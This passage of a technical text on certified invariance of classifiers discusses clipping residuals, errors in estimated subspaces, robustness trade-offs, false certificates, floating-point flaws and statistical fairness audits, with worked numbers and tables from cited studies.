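Clipping is a much bigger problem in large images. Suppose n values in a 224 by 224 colour image are already at 1 when the light brightens by t. Those values stay at 1 and the rest rise by t, so the residual has length t√(n(1 − n/d)). If 1% of the values are saturated, a brightening of 0.1 leaves a residual of about 3.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, smoothing gives a certified radius of 0.641, which the residual from the same brightening exceeds once 42 of the 150,528 values are saturated.

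### A subspace that is slightly wrong

If the builder removes an estimated subspace instead of the true V, part of every true perturbation gets through. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the two subspaces, which have the same dimension. Removing the estimated subspace shortens the part of δ in the true V to at most sin θ times its length, and it cannot lengthen the rest. The decision therefore holds whenever

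sin θ · ‖Pδ‖ + ‖Qδ‖ < R,

where P and Q refer to the true subspace.

If the true V is at an angle of 5° to the modelled subspace, a shift of length 10 along V can have a component of 0.87 outside that subspace, since sin 5° is 0.087. A radius of 0.641 then covers shifts along V only up to length 7.35, even if they have no other residual, although the guarantee was supposed to hold for shifts of any length along V.

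For uniform brightness in a 224 by 224 colour image, a length of 7.35 is a change of only 0.019 per value, or about five steps on the 256-level scale. Covering a brightness change of 0.2 with the same radius would require an angle below 0.5°. Uniform brightness has a formula, so its direction doesn't have to be estimated. For a direction learned from data, an angle that small is hard to achieve. In the test by Bai and colleagues, 4,096 pairs in a space of only 96 dimensions gave an angle of 0.9°.

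When a perturbation follows a curved path, the residual, meaning the part outside the modelled subspace, grows with the square of the angle for small angles. In the ring of eight pixels, a radius of 0.641 covers rotations up to 47° for the pattern with one bright patch but only 16° for the pattern with three. An error in the estimated angle instead produces a residual proportional to the length of the shift, even when the shift is small.

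More data reduces θ only if the data include the kind of change the classifier will face. In simulations for the October 2026 preprint on estimated directions, Rajput found that the ratio of estimation error to eigengap does not indicate when a perturbation comes from outside the modelled family. For example, an engineer can estimate the direction of the change caused by a dimming lamp to within a fraction of a degree and still have no protection when someone replaces the lamp with one of another colour.

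### How many directions are open to an attacker

The damage a residual does depends on its direction as well as its length. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attacker confined to a random subspace of dimension m needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an attacker who can use all d dimensions. For a linear classifier, this is because the projection of the weight vector w onto such a subspace has, on average, m/d of the squared length of w.

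The theorem also states how close the factor for a single random subspace is likely to be to the average. For a linear two-class classifier of 224 by 224 colour images, with m at 1,505 (1% of d), the factor lies between 9.3 and 10.8 with probability at least 99.4%. If the nearest boundary is 0.5 away when all directions are allowed, an attacker restricted to the subspace needs a perturbation of length about 5. Spread over the whole image, that is roughly three steps on the 256-level scale, which few people would notice. For a single random direction, the factor is around 388, but it varies much more between directions.

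For a nonlinear classifier, the boundary must also be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. In the numerical case above, this radius must be at least about 580 times the distance from the image to the boundary, everywhere on the boundary and on both sides. The condition applies only to classes whose boundaries are close to the image. The guaranteed range for the factor then widens to between 8.2 and 15.6, with a probability of at least 98.4%.

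This condition is hard to check for a trained network. Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices of several boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three classes meet. They also measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. The average factor was at most 10% above √(d/m) for m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. For VGG-19, a large network for ImageNet photographs, it was 4% above √(d/m) when m was a hundredth of d.

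The law changes when the attack is limited per pixel instead of by Euclidean length. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that an attack's success depends on ε(m/d)^(1/q), where ε is the limit and the attacker can use m of the d dimensions. For Euclidean length, q is 2, which agrees with the square root. For a per-pixel limit, q is 1, so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs 100 times the limit of an attacker with all of them, rather than 10 times.

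Removing a few directions from the input does little to stop an attacker who can use all the others. Removing a random half of the directions increases the perturbation length the attacker needs by a factor of only 1.41, and removing a single direction makes no measurable difference.

The law is also a poor guide to natural changes, which are not random directions. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that the state-of-the-art networks of the time were vulnerable to small rotations and translations. Such a change has only three parameters, one for the angle and two for the position, so one would expect it to be almost harmless based on the parameter count. Fawzi and colleagues built a structured subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions, with d/m equal to 228. A combination of these words too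 faint to see changed the network's answer to "pineapple".

### Directions that a penalty misses

A builder who uses a training penalty instead of projection must also choose which directions to include. Rajput's May 2026 preprint, *The Matching Principle*, analyses what happens when the penalty omits some of them.

The proof concerns a linear model. Let w₀ be the weights that ordinary training would give, and let M be a matrix that describes which directions the penalty covers. Training with a penalty of strength λ minimises

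½‖w − w₀‖² + λwᵀMw,

and the solution is w = (I + 2λM)⁻¹w₀. As λ grows, the weights shrink to zero in every direction that M covers and do not change at all in the directions it misses. Let C be the average of δδᵀ over the label-preserving changes that occur in deployment. The average squared change in the score is then wᵀCw. Rajput proves that a large enough λ can bring this quantity arbitrarily close to zero, whatever w₀ is, exactly when M covers every direction in which deployment moves the input. Otherwise, some choice of w₀ leaves a floor that no λ removes. Rajput calls this result "coverage or a permanent floor".

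For example, let w₀ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose deployment shifts the second input by 1 or −1. Without a penalty, the average squared change in the score is 0.64. A penalty that covers the second input reduces this to 0.07 at λ = 1 and to 0.0015 at λ = 10, but a penalty that covers only the first input leaves it at 0.64 for every λ.

Exact projection is the limiting case of the penalty. When M = P and λ grows without bound, w approaches the projected weight vector Qw₀. The theorem shows that the residual keeps its full effect under penalties, just as the split of δ shows that it does under projection.

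When the directions are unknown, Rajput recommends penalising them all equally, which misses none. In the linear model, this protects less than it appears to. With M = I and λ = 1, every weight shrinks to a third of its old value. The change in score that a perturbation causes shrinks by the same factor, but so does the difference in score between two classes. Once the builder rescales the threshold, the classifier makes the same decisions as before, with the same distance to the boundary.

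Rajput's synthetic test fits this reading. The data have 50 inputs and five nuisance directions, and the results are averages over 20 random repetitions. With strong nuisance shifts at test time, the mean squared error was 0.101 when training used the true subspace, 0.529 with a wrong subspace of the same size and 0.553 with no protection. The equal penalty gave 0.409, clearly better than the wrong subspace, but it reduced the error relative to no protection by only about a third as much as the true subspace did.

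The evidence for neural networks is less clear-cut. Rajput added a known 16-dimensional nuisance to images of clothing and compared two ways of protecting a small network. The table shows accuracy on the shifted images, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | True directions | Wrong directions | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 75.8% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Penalty of moderate strength | 64.6% | 61.8% | 44.0% |

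With projection, choosing the wrong directions was almost as bad as doing nothing, as the theorem suggests, but with the penalty, the wrong directions helped nearly as much as the right ones. The 2.8-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. The theorem describes the limit of a very strong penalty, and a moderate penalty in a nonlinear network evidently also reduces sensitivity in directions it did not target. *The Matching Principle* is a single-author preprint, and Rajput lists proving its coverage theorem for nonlinear networks as an open problem.

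### Whether hardening some directions weakens others

So far, the classifier has been no less robust to perturbations in the unmodelled directions than before. It could become less robust to them, because a classifier that discards one kind of information has to rely more on another, which may be easier to perturb.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a task where this is unavoidable. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time, and each of d weak features equals ηy, for a small η, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

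One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.04. This is enough to reverse the average of each weak feature, so the sum points to the wrong label, but it barely changes the strong feature. Another attacker may change the features by a total of 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature but has little effect on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

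The example also applies to projection. Suppose the strong feature comes from a sensor that drifts, and the builder removes that feature. The classifier must then rely on the weak features, which exposes it to the attacker who changes every feature slightly. Whether this makes the classifier less robust depends on how perturbations are measured. By Euclidean length, the weak features are safer, because changing each of 10,000 features by 0.04 takes a perturbation of length 4, while flipping the strong feature takes one of length 2.

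Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for small changes to every pixel paired with rotations and translations. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained against one kind. Training against three norms on the digits did much worse, and the network classified only about half of the images correctly under attack. Part of that failure came from the training method, which made the attacks used in training ineffective without making the network robust.

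*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, using classifiers that give the same answer when an image is shifted and wraps around at the edges. A linear score with this property must weight every pixel equally, so it depends only on total brightness.

Suppose the two classes are a white dot and a black dot on a grey background, with values 1, −1 and 0. An unconstrained linear classifier can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. An invariant one can only compare total brightness, so an attacker can cancel the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. This change has length 1/√d, or 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If the builder also makes the linear classifier invariant to uniform brightness, it has no information left to separate the classes. Each invariance is reasonable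 by itself, so a builder who checked them one at a time would miss the problem.

Singla and colleagues found that trained fully connected networks withstood attacks better than shift-invariant convolutional ones on two small image datasets, and that making a convolutional network less invariant made it more robust. On larger datasets, they compared architectures that differ in many other ways, so those results are weaker evidence about the effect of invariance. In synthetic data, they found that invariance reduced robustness only when it reduced the margin between the classes.

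This suggests that a trade-off is not inevitable, and a theoretical result supports that view. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, training for invariance to transformations such as small rotations does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. But the result covers only unaltered images and images transformed in these ways, so it leaves open whether the network becomes more sensitive to other kinds of change.

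Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, reports an experiment that seems to bear on this case. It compares three ways of training a small image network on CIFAR-10: ordinary training, training on attacked images, and training that keeps the internal features stable under random noise that is equal in all directions. The experiment measures the features' overall sensitivity to the input and a layout score, which is the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres (lower is better).

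| Training | Overall sensitivity | Layout score | Accuracy kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 52% |
| On attacked images | 2.99 | 1.353 | 86% |
| Stable under random noise | 8.08 | 0.904 | 83% |

Training on attacked images reduced overall sensitivity by more than a factor of ten but gave the worst layout score. Rajput explains that the training suppresses sensitivity in the attacker's direction but can leave it in other directions. This is possible, but the layout score does not measure sensitivity in any direction. Training on attacked images also came out best in the last column, which gives the share of its accuracy that a simple classifier reading the features keeps under strong random noise. Most of these figures come from a single training run. The experiment shows that a single sensitivity number can hide a change in how a network arranges its classes,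 but it is weak evidence that hardening one direction made another more vulnerable.

The constructed examples show that a trade-off can exist, and Tramèr and Boneh found a moderate one in their experiments. These results concern small changes in very many directions. When V is spanned by a few well-chosen directions, a builder can measure the trade-off by certifying the residual radius before and after projection.

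### Certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who goes outside the certified set can change a classifier's answer and also get the wrong answer certified. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a smoothed classifier gave them a wrong label and certified it. The alterations were smooth and hard to see, but larger than the radius certified for the original image.

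The table shows the average certified radius for unaltered images and for altered images with wrong labels.

| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered | Altered and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the right ones. Ghiasi and colleagues state this as a general finding, but in their ImageNet results at the two higher noise levels, the right labels had larger certificates. The altered images still received substantial certificates at those levels, so a user who saw only the label and the radius would have had little reason to be suspicious.

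As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, the certificates were technically correct, since the classifier gives every input close to the altered image x′ the same wrong label. The certified balls around the original and x′ have different labels, so they cannot overlap, and the alteration must be at least as long as the sum of their radii. For CIFAR-10 images with the average radii at σ = 0.5, this minimum is 1.12. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this length shifts each colour value by about five steps on the 256-level scale, so the requirement does not force a visible change.

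The same reasoning applies to a classifier that is exactly invariant along V, with residuals in place of full perturbations. Moving along V does not help the attacker, but any residual at least as long as the sum of the two radii may produce an input with a wrong label and a valid certificate. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine.

### Making room for the residual

Widening V can account for clipping, but it discards information the classifier could use. In the four-pixel example, brightening by between 0.2 and 0.4 clips only the first pixel, and the residual is always a multiple of (−3, 1, 1, 1). Adding this direction to V makes the classifier exactly invariant to all such brightening of this image. The enlarged V also contains (1, 0, 0, 0), so the classifier can no longer use the first pixel. An image whose second pixel is brightest would need another direction.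 Including a direction for every pixel would make V the whole space, and the classifier would then give every image the same output.

Another form of this reply keeps only the directions that clean data use. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Subspace Defense* for the internal features of language models. They found that the features of clean sentences and the changes caused by attacks each occupy a low-dimensional subspace, with little overlap between the two. Projecting onto the clean subspace greatly reduced the effect of attacks but did not remove it, because some of the attack lies in directions that the clean sentences need, and no choice of V can separate those. To reduce what remains, they added a training term that pushes the kept and discarded features towards statistical independence.

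Instead of widening V, a builder can certify the same classifier against several perturbation sets, for example a range of brightness shifts and a small norm ball. It has to be the same classifier because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, combining two classifiers that are each robust to one kind of change may give a system robust to neither.

Such a union does not cover changes made together. The original four-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.3. Darkening by 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.2, and the worst perturbation of length 0.1 reduces it by 0.173, so the classifier withstands either one alone. Together they reduce it by 0.373, which changes the predicted class. A weaker attacker has to split a fixed budget between the two, for example by applying half of the darkening and half of the other perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to the union is enough against this attacker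 for linear classifiers and norm balls. They also prove, in their model, that it is not enough for small pixel changes combined with rotations and translations, even if the classifier is linear.

The certificate should therefore cover every sum of an allowed change along V and a residual up to some length. The cylinder does this for an exactly invariant classifier. For a bounded certificate, the builder can prove a lower bound on the margin over the allowed range in V and divide it by a Lipschitz constant of the margin to get the residual length. For brightness shifts of up to 0.2, the original classifier's margin never falls below 0.1 and has Lipschitz constant √3, so the decision is safe for any of those shifts plus any residual shorter than 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058. Smoothing with separate noise levels along and across V also covers combined changes, in one step.

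None of this helps when the residual is longer than the certified radius, and the system would then do better to abstain. But a deployed system receives only x + δ, and it cannot compute Qδ without the original x. Ghiasi and colleagues show that the certified radius is no substitute for knowing Qδ.

The system can sometimes bound the residual from the received image alone. Suppose the light can brighten by at most t, and n values in the received image are at 1. Clipping can have removed at most t from each of those values and nothing from the others, so the residual is at most t√n. If this bound is smaller than the radius certified at the received image, the label is the same as it would have been for the original. Otherwise, the system abstains. This rule is sound for clipping, provided the limit t is correct and nothing else has changed the image. With t = 0.1 and a radius of 0.641, the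 system accepts a photograph with up to 41 saturated values. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a bright window or a patch of sky can contain thousands, so the system would abstain on many ordinary photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

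## How an invariance claim can be audited

The rule for accepting clipped images is sound only if the builder's limit t on brightening is correct, so people who rely on the system have reason to check t as well as the rest of the claim. In an audit, someone other than the builder checks the claim on the deployed system. How much an audit can establish depends mainly on whether the auditor has access to the network's weights, its gradients, or only its outputs.

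### Weights, gradients and queries

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the proof. For exact invariance by projection, the auditor only has to recompute W₁B and check that it is zero. For a bounded certificate, the auditor reruns the verifier. If the builder used branch and bound, the auditor can instead take the final list of boxes, check that they cover the claimed range, and compute a lower bound on the margin in each. This takes about half as many bounds as the original search, because a search that ends with N boxes also had to bound the N − 1 larger boxes it split. Using a different verifier for the check also guards against bugs in the builder's. The proof applies only to the weights that were checked, so the auditor still has to confirm that the deployed device uses them.

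If the network is too large to verify, an auditor with access to gradients can search V for a change that flips the label. If the changed input is x + Ba, the gradient of the margin m with respect to the coefficients a is Bᵀ∇m. The auditor repeatedly replaces a with a − ηBᵀ∇m, where η is a step size, keeps a within the claimed region, and stops if the label changes. One flip disproves the claim, but the search can miss flips, so finding none does not prove it. With the earlier margin of 0.3 − 30t², a search that starts at t = 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A search that starts at t = 0.01 with η = 0.1 moves to 0.07 and then to 0.49, well past the flip at 0.1. It therefore helps to start from many random points.

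An auditor who can only submit inputs and read labels has to rely on sampling. If a random shift flips the label with probability q, the chance that n independent shifts all leave it unchanged is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is below 5% if q exceeds 0.1%, so an auditor who sees no flips in 3,000 shifts can conclude with 95% confidence that q is at most about 0.1%. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many queries.

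That bound holds only for the distribution from which the auditor drew the shifts, and it does not cover the worst case. The original four-pixel classifier changes its answer when the image darkens by more than 0.3. Suppose the builder claims that the answer is the same for all shifts between −0.3002 and 0.3002. The claim is false, but 3,000 shifts drawn uniformly at random from this range all miss the change 37% of the time. If the auditor also uses a new image for every shift, the bound applies only to the average over images.

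Queries can reveal more when V has few dimensions. If the system returns scores, k + 1 queries are enough to estimate the gradient along all k directions, so the auditor can run the gradient search without seeing the weights. For an 8-bit image shifted by whole brightness levels, trying all 511 shifts shows whether the claim holds for that image. Queries also test the system's real preprocessing and arithmetic, which an inspection of the weights can miss.

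A dishonest builder might recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a better-behaved model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) requires the audit to be secure and treats the audited party as a possible adversary. Mixing the shifted inputs with ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognise.

### Searching a sensitive subspace

Fairness researchers have developed audits that search a subspace directly. In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) aim to keep a model's performance the same when an input moves along sensitive directions, such as those associated with gender or race. They measure the distance between two people as the length of Q(x₁ − x₂), so the distance is zero between people who differ only along V.

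If the data include the sensitive attribute, a logistic regression can be trained to predict it from the other features, and its weight vector gives one direction in the subspace V. This was done for gender in Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 people in which the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Adding the two input coordinates that record gender and race gave V three dimensions. If the attribute is missing, V can be estimated from groups of inputs that the model should treat alike, by subtracting each group's average and keeping the leading singular vectors of the remainders. Nuisance attribute projection estimates telephone effects in much the same way.

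The weight vector can be a poor choice of direction to remove. In the two-entry embedding used earlier to explain concept erasure, the weight vector points 37° away from the difference between the group averages, so removing it leaves 60% of the distance between them.

The audit starts from labelled examples and looks for changed versions on which the model performs badly. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), it searches for the input x that maximises

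loss(x, yᵢ) − λ‖Q(x − xᵢ)‖².

Changes along V are not penalized, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on the residual, the part of a change outside V. The auditor chooses a limit for the average squared residual, and the algorithm raises λ when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. If the average loss is much higher on the changed examples than on the originals, the model performs unequally on comparable people.

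The search can raise the loss of even an exactly invariant classifier because it may use a residual. No shift along V changes the score of the projected four-pixel classifier. But when the loss is the negative of that score and λ = 10, the search finds a residual of length 0.083 that lowers the score by 0.14.

Yurochkin and colleagues also use the search in a training method called SenSR. At each step, SenSR runs the search on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed versions. They prove that the largest possible increase in average loss on a large enough sample is close to that for the whole population, and they call the sample value a certificate of individual fairness. This certificate is weaker than one for a decision because it concerns an average loss, and because a gradient search may miss the true maximum.

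In one experiment, a network classified words as positive or negative from their 300-dimensional vectors. Names should not affect the result, so Yurochkin and colleagues estimated 50 sensitive directions from about 11,000 baby names. They then compared the average scores of 94 test names grouped by race and by gender. To check a change unrelated to names, they also compared a sentence about Italian food with the same sentence about Mexican food.

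| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Food gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Projection left gaps because the test names' vectors lie partly outside V, the span of the 50 directions. If V had contained them, projection would have mapped every test name to zero and closed the race and gender gaps. SenSR nearly closed them when its directions came from the test names, but its food gap was then almost five times as large as when they came from the baby names. A builder who knows the auditor's test names can therefore do very well on them without improving much elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the test cases secret.

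One test on the Adult dataset measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for all copies of a person's record when the copies differed only in gender and race, or only in whether the person was a husband or a wife. An auditor can run this test using only queries to the classifier.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same answer, gender and race changed | Same answer, husband and wife swapped |
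|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Projection | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% |

The 100% for projection follows from the proof, since the gender and race coordinates lie in V. Swapping husband and wife changes coordinates outside V, and on that test projection is only slightly better than ordinary training. SenSR has no such proof and still gives different answers for 1.6% of people when gender and race change. It handles the husband and wife swap much better, but its balanced accuracy is four points lower than that of ordinary training.

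### Statistical tests

A measured increase in loss may partly reflect which people happen to be in the sample. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, developed a test that accounts for this and requires only queries to the model. The test applies when the features have finitely many possible combinations, which lets the auditor find the worst case exactly with a linear program rather than use a gradient search that might miss it.

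The null hypothesis is that replacing people's records with comparable ones, within a budget, can raise the average loss by at most a tolerance the auditor chooses. The auditor rejects it if a lower confidence bound on the largest possible increase exceeds the tolerance. At the 5% level, the test wrongly rejects an acceptable model at most 5% of the time when the sample is large. The bound comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The usual bootstrap can fail because the largest possible increase does not always vary smoothly with the data, so Xue and colleagues draw resamples much smaller than the original sample.

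Xue and colleagues tested classifiers that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using COMPAS, a US dataset. They treated two people as comparable only if they differed in nothing but race or gender. The test statistic is therefore the share of people whom the classifier labels correctly but would mislabel if their race or gender were different. They set the tolerance at 3.65%, the midpoint of various estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent.

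For ordinary logistic regression, this share averaged 6% over 50 repetitions, with an average lower bound of 5%, so the test rejected the model. Reweighting the training data to reduce differences between groups raised the share to 15%. A logistic regression with fewer features, selected with the help of the same test, had a share of 2% and passed. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for the ordinary model.

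Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, extended testing to continuous features. Their test needs gradients, so they consider it most suitable for internal investigators. It runs the search for a fixed number of steps and divides each example's loss after the search by its loss before. The null hypothesis is that the average ratio is at most 1.25. This figure adapts a US employment guideline that every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If n examples have an average ratio r with standard deviation s, the auditor rejects when

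r − 1.645 · s/√n > 1.25.

For large n, this test wrongly rejects a model that meets the tolerance at most 5% of the time, however long the search runs.

Suppose r = 1.4 and s = 1.5. With 400 examples, the left side is 1.277 and the model fails. With 100 examples, it is 1.153 and the model passes. Maity and colleagues control the probability of rejecting a fair model, and they present this control as a basis for certifying fairness. An unfair model can still pass if the sample is small or the search is short. They acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee that the test will detect an unfair model, and they recommend running the search for as long as the computing budget allows.

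To support a claim of invariance, an auditor should pass a model only if an upper confidence bound is below the tolerance. With 400 examples, the upper bound for the example model is 1.523, so it would not pass. Even a low upper bound applies only to changes that the search can find.

The table shows the average of the left side of the test and the number of rejections in ten repetitions.

| Method | Adult: average | Adult: rejected | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: rejected |
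|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.68 | 10 | 2.39 | 10 |
| Projection | 1.66 | 9 | 1.16 | 2 |
| SenSR | 1.02 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

Projection failed the audit nine times on Adult even though it makes the classifier exactly invariant along the removed directions. Maity and colleagues estimated those directions from the training data and the auditor's directions from the test data. The search could therefore move freely along directions that projection had not completely removed, and use small residuals. These rejections do not refute exact invariance along the builder's V, because the test examined a different subspace. Builder and auditor should agree on B before testing invariance, and should separately test whether B describes the real change.

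In a simulation with two features, Maity and colleagues rotated the auditor's direction by 5° and 10°. The test then began to reject some fair models that relied heavily on the legitimate feature.

### Whether the audit result is stable

Noise in the auditor's data can also change the result of an audit. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, studies this for audits that compare each person's prediction with the predictions for the k most similar people. (She is not the Maity who led the 2021 work.)

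Suppose noise moves every person's features by at most ε while all predictions stay fixed. The distance between any two people then changes by at most 2ε, so the gap between a person's distance to their farthest neighbour and their distance to the closest person outside the neighbourhood shrinks by at most 4ε. If this gap was larger than 4ε, the person keeps the same neighbours and the same audit score.

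If the neighbours change and the audit averages scores between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most the number of people who enter or leave the set of neighbours, divided by k. Replacing one neighbour out of ten counts as two changes, so the bound is 0.2, although the average can move by only 0.1. When two people tie for the last place among the neighbours, the gap is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

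In experiments, random noise replaced many more neighbours in COMPAS than in Adult or a bank marketing dataset. Using the median or a trimmed average of the ten scores made the audit more stable than using the worst score, although the worst score is most relevant to a claim about every case.

The analysis does not apply directly to searches along V, which do not use neighbours. Binita Maity's preprint classifies the test by Xue and colleagues as a neighbourhood audit, but they define it by moving probability between comparable people. For audits of this kind, the choice of V is an important source of instability. Xue and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the measure of similarity has only a small effect on their statistic. The 2021 test has a similar bound, but that bound grows exponentially with the length of the search, so it may be of little use for the long searches its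 designers recommend.

### Shifts that erase the image

An auditor who has checked the proof still has to check the effect of rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size and reaches 8 near 10⁸. If 10⁸ is added to every pixel of an image with values between 0 and 1, every result rounds to exactly 10⁸, and the image is lost before the projection can subtract the shift.

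The table shows the results for the four-pixel image if all calculations after the first rounding are exact. The projected classifier outputs A for scores of at least 0.4.

| Uniform shift | Spacing | Pixels after subtracting the shift | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tiny | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.70 | A |
| 10⁶ | 0.0625 | (0.8125, 0.625, 0.1875, 0.375) | 0.75 | A |
| 10⁷ | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.50 | A |
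| 10⁸ | 8 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |

Rounding can break invariance even when the projection is built into the first-layer weights. If it leaves an entry of W₁QB at 3 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero, a shift of 10⁷ changes the input of the corresponding hidden unit by 0.3.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a claim of exact invariance holds only for shifts small enough that rounding cannot change the decision. Ordinary images never shift by 10⁸, but other data can contain numbers that large. A timestamp in seconds since 1970 is now above 1.7 billion, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart. Subtracting a reference time in 64-bit or integer arithmetic before converting to 32 bits avoids this loss of precision.

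### Rounding errors in certificates

Floating-point rounding can make a certified radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this to find label changes inside certified balls. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and takes a perturbation in that direction with length equal to the certified radius. It then tries many slightly different floating-point versions of the perturbation. Some change the label although their computed length is still within the radius. The attack works on unmodified models, whereas earlier work had used specially crafted models or inputs.

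With perturbation lengths computed by ordinary software, the attack succeeded on over 50% of random linear classifiers, up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% of the time on a neural network. If the certificates were sound, all these rates would be zero. Part of this success could come from underestimating the perturbation's length, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test with a guaranteed upper bound on the length. The rates were lower but still above zero.

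Jin and colleagues show that no fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is large enough in general, because the rounding error depends on the number of features and operations. They could still attack some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and always rounds them outwards, so the lower bound on the radius is safe to report.

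The proof behind randomized smoothing also assumes that noise hides the exact starting point, which can fail in floating-point arithmetic. Adding noise to 0 preserves the noise's last digits, while adding it to 1 rounds many of them away, so a classifier could use those digits to tell which input it received. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give an example where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although a perturbation of length 0.8 changes the label. They also show how to obtain false certificates for CIFAR-10.

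Their repair assumes only a source of fair coin flips, and it is about as fast as ordinary smoothing when inputs take values from a fixed grid, as 8-bit images do. For the image classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the usual ones. The flaw may therefore matter little when the builder is honest, but an auditor cannot assume that.

Verifiers can also analyse a different calculation from the one the device performs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions in a network can depend on the processor and the software library, so the same weights can produce different scores on two machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a verifier's theoretical soundness does not carry over to deployed networks. An auditor can fix the hardware, software and order of operations and prove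 the bound for that configuration, or use a looser bound that holds for every order. Rerunning a few queries on the device can detect a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

### What an audit report must state

A reader can use the result only if the report defines the claim precisely enough for someone else to repeat the check. The entries for the original four-pixel classifier might look like this.

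| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| V and its source | the line through (1, 1, 1, 1), from the formula for uniform brightness |
| Region covered | at the image (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4): shifts from −0.2 to 0.2, plus any residual of length up to 0.057 |
| Preprocessing | none between the sensor and the classifier; values below 0 or above 1 are clipped, which counts towards the residual |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit, with processor and library versions; interval bounds on the margin |
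| Residuals in the field | 300 new pairs of images, none with a residual longer than 0.057 |

If V is estimated from data, the report should also give the number of pairs and an estimate of the angle between V and the true subspace. For a smoothed classifier, it should give the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level.

Only field data can show whether real changes stay inside the certified region. The auditor records the same object before and after a change, such as a machine part under two lamp settings, subtracts one image from the other to get δ, and computes the length of Qδ. If none of 300 independent pairs exceeds the certified length, at most 1% of such changes do, with 95% confidence. The pairs must not include any that the builder used to estimate V, and the auditor should report the results separately for each kind of change.

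In large images, ordinary camera noise may exceed the certified radius. If the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale, two 224 by 224 photographs of a motionless scene under an unchanged lamp differ by a length of about 2.2, which is more than a certified radius of 0.641. Random noise is usually far less harmful than the worst perturbation of the same length, so the classifier may still give both photographs the same label. The report should therefore give both the share of field pairs whose residual is within the certified radius and the share whose label changed.
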